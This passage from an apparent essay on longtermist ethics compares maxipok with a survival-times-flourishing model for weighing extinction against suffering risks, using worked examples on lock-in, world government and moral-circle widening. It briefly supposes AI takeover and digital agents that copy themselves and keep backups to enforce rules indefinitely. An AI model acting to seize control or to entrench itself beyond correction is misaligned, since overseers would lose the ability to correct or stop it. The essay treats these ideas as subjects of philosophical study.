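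They use this to answer persistence skepticism, their name for the objection that the effects of every event short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually disappear. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* expresses a similar intuition about the past. He writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars and the Black Death are "mere ripples" that have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. If wars that killed tens of millions of people had so little lasting effect, one might doubt that a law about digital minds would matter in a million years.

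MacAskill and Assadi first reply that persistence skepticism would justify only the narrower rule of maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, not maxipok. Preventing a misaligned AI takeover wouldn't raise that probability, because even an AI system that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

If persistence skepticism were true, a regime of torment would wash out along with everything else, so it could not be permanent. If vast suffering persisted anyway, it would be because surviving civilisations tended towards it whatever anyone had done earlier. People today could then change the amount of very long-run suffering only by changing the chance that civilisation survives, which is the opposite of what most people who work on s-risks hope to do. Both the probability view and the quality view therefore need persistence skepticism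 to be false, at least as advice about what to work on.

Their second reply is that new technology could make things permanent in ways that were impossible in the past. One way is through enforcement by AI. Dictators die, and officials who enforce a constitution gradually reinterpret it. But digital agents could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload earlier versions to check that their goals had not changed. They could enforce their own rules or rules that humans had written.

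The other mechanism is the division of space. MacAskill and Assadi think a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against a much better-resourced attacker, because of the distances involved, the difficulty of hitting targets light-years away and the protection of dust clouds. The defender could also credibly threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. If so, whoever first settled a star system might keep it forever.

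Defences that prevent conquest would also prevent anyone from rescuing victims later. A cruel group could hold on to its territory even if nearly everyone else in the galaxy wanted to stop it.

All of this is speculative. Nobody has tested whether an AI system could preserve a constitution for a million years, and history, which is full of ripples, is poor evidence about agents that do not age. But the objection has to be almost certainly right to make lasting effects unimportant. Suppose that an improvement to society normally fades, halving every thousand years. Added up over all time, it is worth about

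1,000 / ln 2 ≈ 1,443

years of the original improvement. If lock-in would preserve the same improvement for a billion years, a lock-in probability of about 1 in 700,000 is enough to double its expected value, and a probability of 1 per cent makes it worth several thousand times as much.

The probability in this calculation has to be the chance that lock-in preserves the difference somebody makes today, which may be much lower than the chance of lock-in. A reform could fade in the next fifty years, before anything became permanent, or a dictator could later seize power and lock in something unrelated. A reform would also have no expected value if its effects on the eventual lock-in were as likely to be bad as good. MacAskill and Assadi's example of the dictator with ten years in power shows how an early event could determine a later lock-in, but we cannot infer from one imagined path how common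 such paths are.

### What lock-in can make permanent

Lock-in is often described as though it could lead only to a good future or a terrible one. Some cases do have only two outcomes. If a sadist either gains permanent control of everything or does not, the important number is the probability that he does.

The division of space could be very different. MacAskill and Assadi include the proportions of space resources under different systems of values among the things that events this century might fix indefinitely. Suppose that groups are about to divide the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, and that cruel groups will get 3 per cent of them. A better agreement would reduce this to 2 per cent. If a cruel star system is as bad as an ordinary one is good, the value of the future rises from

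0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 to 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

The agreement prevents torment in 10²⁰ star systems. But lock-in would have happened on the same day under either agreement, and astronomical suffering was certain under both, so the probability of a suffering catastrophe has not changed. Someone who holds the quality view would count the whole benefit as a rise of 0.02 in the value of the future.

Lock-in supports the probability view because it happens at a particular date, but it also supports the quality view because what becomes permanent on that date can vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi propose both delaying lock-in, for example with a temporary ban on claiming extraterrestrial resources, and improving it when it happens. Delay makes sense on either view if people will use the time to learn which minds can suffer.

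### When a slow loss becomes irremediable

Lock-in can also happen without a treaty or coup. The LessWrong essay *state space of x risk trajectories* describes history as a path through possible states of the world. Some of these states are absorbing, meaning that a path that enters one never leaves. A society could drift slowly towards such a state and still cross its boundary at a definite moment, but the boundary could also be blurred.

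Suppose a society exploits digital minds, and reformers have a 10 per cent chance of ending the practice in the first century. Each century they fail, the economy comes to depend more on the practice, and their chance in the next century halves.

| Centuries without reform | Chance of reform in the next century | Chance that reform never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 95% |
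| 3 | 1.25% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.4% |

This society will probably end up beyond feasible repair, as Bostrom's definition of flawed realization requires, but it doesn't clearly reach that point in any particular century. Most of the danger was present from the start. If the chance of reform had stayed at 10 per cent, the practice would almost certainly end, after a thousand years on average. An observer in the first century might be unable to tell these two societies apart.

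Whether a flaw is remediable also depends on what counts as feasible. A contented society could have the technology to free every digital mind and still never want to. If feasibility is about physical and technical means, the flaw is remediable for as long as the society lasts, so the future is not an existential catastrophe even though the victims suffer forever. It seems better to ask how likely people are to fix the flaw, in line with Greaves's definition in terms of expected value. Calling the flaw irremediable would then require a cut-off probability.

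Some slow losses would fail the test on any reading. Suppose that a civilisation lasts a billion years, and that for the first million of them every life in it is miserable, before a reform makes everyone happy. If miserable lives are as bad as happy ones are good, and the population stays the same size, the future is worth

0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998

of what it would have been worth without the misery. Nobody would say that the civilisation had lost its potential. But if 10³⁰ people lived over the whole period, 10²⁷ of them had miserable lives, and the reform came too late to help any of those who had already died.

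## What the choice of model changes in practice

If complete, both models give an action the same value, so the choice between them would make no practical difference to someone who could work out the expected value of every option. Hardly anyone can, so people rely on simpler rules, such as maximising the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and these rules sometimes lead to different actions.

### A world government with a small chance of torment

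*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would end a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by harming diversity and freedom. Under Maxipok, forming it would be the better choice, even though expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. Forming it would raise expected value only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

Nobody in this example suffers on an astronomical scale. To bring in an s-risk, suppose that the government would do no harm to diversity or freedom, but has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning into a permanent state of torment worth −10. Expected value with the government is then

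0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.989,

which is slightly lower than 0.99.

| | Probability of avoiding catastrophe | S | F | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Government with a 5% loss of value | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Government with a 0.1% chance of torment | 0.999 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Someone who counts torment as a catastrophe and follows maxipok would form either government. Someone who uses the S × F model would form neither, because F falls by more than S rises. But someone who classified the torment as survival and looked only at S would also choose the government, believing it perfectly safe.

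The decision about torment is close. Accepting the government is a mistake only if the torment is worth less than −9. Someone who scores the worst possible future at −1 should accept the government, since its expected value would be 0.998. For someone who scores the torment at −10, the highest acceptable chance of it is about 0.09 per cent, whereas under maxipok it is 1 per cent, eleven times as high.

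The two approaches also give different reasons to improve the plan. MacAskill and Assadi recommend adding reauthorization clauses to major international laws and treaties, so that they lapse unless people renew them. If such a clause halved the chance of permanent torment, expected value would be 0.9995 − 0.005 = 0.9945, and the government would be worth forming. A follower of maxipok would see only a gain of 0.0005 in a plan they had already accepted, and might give up the clause to get a quick agreement.

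Cases like these do not show that maxipok is a bad rule of thumb. In the forum discussion of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, the commenter who defended maxipok as a heuristic rejected "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who tries to do good impartially should adopt it as their guiding principle. The world government example counts against that stronger claim. Before discarding the heuristic, the commenter would want practical guidance on finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. Another commenter pointed out that maxipok is easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, even if they could never agree on which values to make permanent.

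This is a good defence of maxipok for most decisions about extinction. With s-risks, though, the exceptions are fairly easy to spot in advance, because they arise when an action makes extinction less likely and torment more likely. Someone worried about s-risks could do the full calculation for these decisions and follow maxipok for the rest.

In place of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The design of the world government would qualify, since the chance of torment alone lowers expected value by 0.011, or about 1 per cent. They advise avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. This advice is more useful than maxipok to someone worried about s-risks, but much vaguer.

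### Which world gets saved

An impending catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world it would destroy. The world government example leaves out this evidence, because it assumes that the future is worth the same whichever catastrophe people prevent.

MacAskill and Trammell give an example of two possible worlds, a well-run one where Flourishing (F) is 19 per cent and a badly run one where it is 1 per cent. The badly run world accounts for 0.19 of the total catastrophe risk of 0.20, so someone who had prevented a catastrophe should be 95 per cent confident of being in that world. Their estimate of F should therefore fall from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

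In a note, MacAskill and Trammell add that on some moral views the new estimate could be negative, even if the future is good on average. Worlds with a high risk of extinction may well have a higher risk of threats and other sources of astronomical suffering, in which case saving those worlds could do harm.

It doesn't take much suffering to produce this result. Suppose that the badly run world, if it survives, has a 2 per cent chance of a hellish future worth −2. Its Flourishing is then

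0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × (−2) ≈ −0.03,

and the average for the two worlds is still a respectable 8 per cent. But the expected value of a world saved from catastrophe is

0.95 × (−0.03) + 0.05 × 0.19 ≈ −0.019.

Maxipok would favour preventing the catastrophe, since 98 per cent of the badly run worlds that survive avoid hell. The S × F model would too, if one raised S and left F at 8 per cent. It gives the right answer only if F changes along with S.

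Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) introduced this argument to longtermists, and he reports that neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of it before he raised it with them. He imagines that people might become peaceful for good, or that human rage might keep leading to world wars and mass torture. If the future is very good in the peaceful case and very bad in the violent one, the danger that war will end the world is a consolation. He compares this danger to a fuse that cuts off the lights before the house burns down with the family inside.

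On this reasoning, the cause of a catastrophe matters as well as its probability. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. In the example with hellish futures, deflecting an asteroid would be worth about 0.08, while preventing a catastrophe caused by bad government would be worth −0.019. Trammell suggests that someone with such beliefs might support protection against asteroids but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that tries to prevent nuclear war.

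One commenter on the essay objected that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which reveal little about how violent people are. Trammell replied that as long as some of the Initiative's work prevents deliberate wars, it still saves violent worlds disproportionately, but he accepted that the difference from the asteroid case might be small. Another commenter doubted that human nature is fixed enough for one person's attempt to start a war to be much evidence about everyone else. Lukas Gloor commented in 2022 that he often found himself using this kind of reasoning but was not sure it had ever given him a useful conclusion.

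The correlation could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell point out that if computers can do far more with the same amount of processing than they do now, AI systems may become dangerous more quickly, but a good future could also contain more value. Worlds at risk from AI would then be especially worth saving. Another problem with opposing work to prevent wars is that a war might not simply end in extinction. It could involve the threats that make violent worlds so bad, and the survivors might live under a crueller regime than before.

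### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, effective altruists held a public debate and vote, the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, on whether it is better, "on the margin", to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The week's *Discussion Thread* used "on the margin" to refer to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two, and "our" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The organisers counted futures full of suffering under the value of the future, so the debate treated s-risks as losses in the quality of the future.

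The definition of extinction excluded cases where an AI system killed every human and built a civilisation of its own, so most work to prevent an AI takeover would count as improving the future. One voter thought this so far from the ordinary meaning that they ignored the definition.

Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that accompanied the vote, shows how much depended on this. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, as the organisers defined it, at much less than 1 per cent. MacAskill suggested 1 to 5 per cent for the chance of passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI, put it at around 90 per cent without such a halt. Colbourn is more pessimistic about AI, but he also thinks an AI system that replaced humanity would probably not count as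 life or matter morally. If he had thought it would, the same forecast would have given him a reason to vote the other way.

MacAskill proposed replacing the vote with a choice between four aims: ensuring that there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. This would be an improvement for anyone interested in s-risks. The original question put preventing a cruel dictatorship and stopping AI systems from simulating suffering minds in the same group as making a pleasant future more pleasant. Under MacAskill's proposal, the first would count as making human-controlled futures better and the second as making AI-controlled futures better.

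Some voters did give suffering as their reason. One, a negative utilitarian, wrote that there is nothing bad about extinction itself. Another expected the far future to be worse than nothing on its current course, and therefore thought that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. When somebody asked why people with this view should not try to make extinction more likely, the reply was that this would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing.

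In the symposium, the philanthropic adviser Tyler John said he tended to give s-risks low priority because he expected suffering, whether accidental or intentional, to be a very small part of what humanity's descendants do with their energy. But he was less sure about extreme futures. Maximising pleasure didn't appeal to him much, while maximising suffering sounded terrible, so he worried that the best futures might not be all that good and the worst might be very bad.

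Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, used the procreation asymmetry to argue for improving the quality of the long-run future. On his view, preventing extinction would benefit only the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future could affect an astronomical number of beings.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied with an argument against the idea that adding happy people is neutral. His argument uses four possible outcomes. Each number is how well a person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

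| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it has two people with good lives in place of one with a miserable life. B and C are equally good, because they have equally many people at the same levels of welfare. D has the same people as C and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should think it at least as good. (Mogensen says the total is higher in D, but it is 9 in both.) D is therefore at least as good as B, so if B is better than A, D is too. But D differs from A only by adding Cara, who is happy. Anyone who thinks that adding her makes the world no better has to deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen finds absurd.

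St Jules found the example compelling, but he took it as a reason to doubt that outcomes have a single ranking rather than a reason to give up the asymmetry. If Mogensen is right, a person who wants to prevent miserable lives must also give some weight to happy ones, and extinction would then be a far greater loss than the deaths of those alive at the time.

When a participant asked what anyone would do differently, the changes people suggested were modest. One person said that if quality matters more, protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes becomes less important and work on the rights of digital minds becomes more important. More caution in developing advanced AI would be good either way. A post on the EA Forum argued that activities that serve both aims have more leverage than those that only improve the future. John, who voted moderately in favour of quality, admitted he put more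 resources into reducing extinction risk, partly because he didn't want to die in his thirties.

### Neglectedness and tractability

Two days into the debate, David Manheim asked in the title of an EA Forum essay, "but is increasing the value of futures tractable?" Many voters had the same doubt. One favoured work to prevent extinction mainly because they had an "unfortunately-dim view" of what people could do about the quality of the future.

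MacAskill and Trammell agree that this is where their case is most likely to fail. They suggest that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving, which they call a rough guess, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, which they regard as their least certain estimate. They treat the two as roughly cancelling out, but if the estimates are at opposite ends of their ranges, the combined factor could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. This hardly matters if Flourishing is a problem on 100 times the scale, as they believe, but it matters a great deal for s-risks, which in an earlier example were about as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. Work on s-risks could then be ten times better or worse than work on survival.

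MacAskill and Trammell's argument about neglectedness starts from how much people would pay to stay alive. The United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. Nobody expects the government to spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell think more money will become available as the danger becomes obvious. Tremlett was sceptical about using the $10 million figure this way, because officials designed it for choosing between much smaller investments.

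There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well. Demand for preventing s-risks varies with the risk. A cruel and permanent dictatorship would threaten voters and their children, and MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that people already care a lot about avoiding authoritarian rule. Suffering digital minds would have no votes, and people who profit from them might oppose giving them rights. The estimate of 10 to 100 times may therefore be too high for some agential s-risks and too low for incidental ones. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* argued that suffering is more neglected than extinction, citing an estimate that the world spends less than $200 million a year on advocacy for farmed animals, although that figure is weak evidence about spending on s-risks.

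Tractability is harder to judge. People can often reduce extinction risks without much agreement, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment or building shelters. Protecting digital minds or dividing up space fairly would probably require laws, and perhaps treaties. Work meant to influence events after advanced AI arrives may also be irrelevant by then.

On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. Suppose each doubling of resources solves a tenth of a typical problem. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only a hundredth of it, so solving a tenth would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If a problem were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve all of it, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. MacAskill and Trammell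 also say they were once very sceptical about work on AI takeover, when it could be done in only one or two places, and that dozens of organisations now work on it.

The general argument that problems tend to be about equally tractable does not cover those for which nobody has a plan of attack, such as time travel. Some work on s-risks clearly has a plan, since people can study which minds might suffer or campaign for laws to protect them. It is less obvious that anyone has a plan for preventing threats between civilisations that do not exist yet. People working on AI takeover can also test their methods on today's systems, whereas it may be impossible to tell whether a campaign has changed how anyone will treat digital minds in a thousand years. The argument gives some reason to explore s-risk work, but not to assume that all of it will be about as tractable as other work on the future.

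### Widening moral concern and preventing conflict

The choice of model can affect which work on s-risks takes priority. Two examples of such work are widening moral concern so that more people care about animals and digital minds, and preventing conflict between powerful agents, such as states or advanced AI systems.

In the earlier example, the future has a 20 per cent chance of being worthless, a 1 per cent chance of being hellish, with a value of −2, and a 79 per cent chance of being good, with a value of 0.10. Suppose that wider moral concern would reduce the suffering in good futures and raise their value to 0.105. Preventing conflict would not change that value, but it would shift 0.2 percentage points of probability from worthless futures to good ones, by averting wars that would have killed everyone, and 0.1 percentage points from hellish futures to good ones, by stopping terrible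 threats from being carried out.

| | Widening moral concern | Preventing conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe | 0 | +0.003 |
| Change in S | 0 | +0.002 |
| Change in F | +0.0049 | +0.0027 |
| Gain in expected value | 0.00395 | 0.0023 |

With these invented numbers, widening moral concern is the better choice. A follower of maxipok would give it no credit, because it doesn't make any catastrophe less likely. The quality view is the natural way to describe this kind of work, because the work makes small improvements to many possible futures.

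Preventing conflict fits the probability view better, because it stops particular wars and threats. But 0.0021 of its 0.0023 gain comes from averting the hellish futures. Someone who treated all catastrophes alike would miss this and might put most of their effort into preventing wars that would cause extinction, which account for two-thirds of the catastrophes averted but less than a tenth of the benefit. It makes more sense to count both the wars and the threats as catastrophes but record the threats separately, as in the third view.

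The table leaves out some reasons to prefer one or the other. In the comments on his essay, Trammell said that widening moral concern improves the world if it survives, without the danger of saving a bad one. If wider concern also made wars less likely, it would do so mainly in worlds where it had spread, which would tend to be the better ones. Preventing conflict directly would save more of the violent worlds, but it would also remove some of the threats that make them bad.

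St Jules suggested in the symposium that a person may have a better chance of slightly changing values before they become permanent than of determining whether humanity goes extinct. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so one person is very unlikely to make the difference, whereas values can vary continuously. Someone who ignores very small probabilities of making a difference might therefore prefer to work on values.

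Widening moral concern could also make threats more effective. In the earlier example, Alice could extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, but only because he cared about them. Suppose wider concern gave people like Alice more to threaten, and moved 0.002 of probability from good futures to hellish ones. The loss would be 0.002 × 2.105, or about 0.0042, more than the 0.00395 gained from making the good futures better. A campaigner who measured success by the average treatment of animals and digital minds in good futures would not notice this loss. To avoid it, they would have to spread concern to the people who might make the threats, or find ways to make extortion fail.
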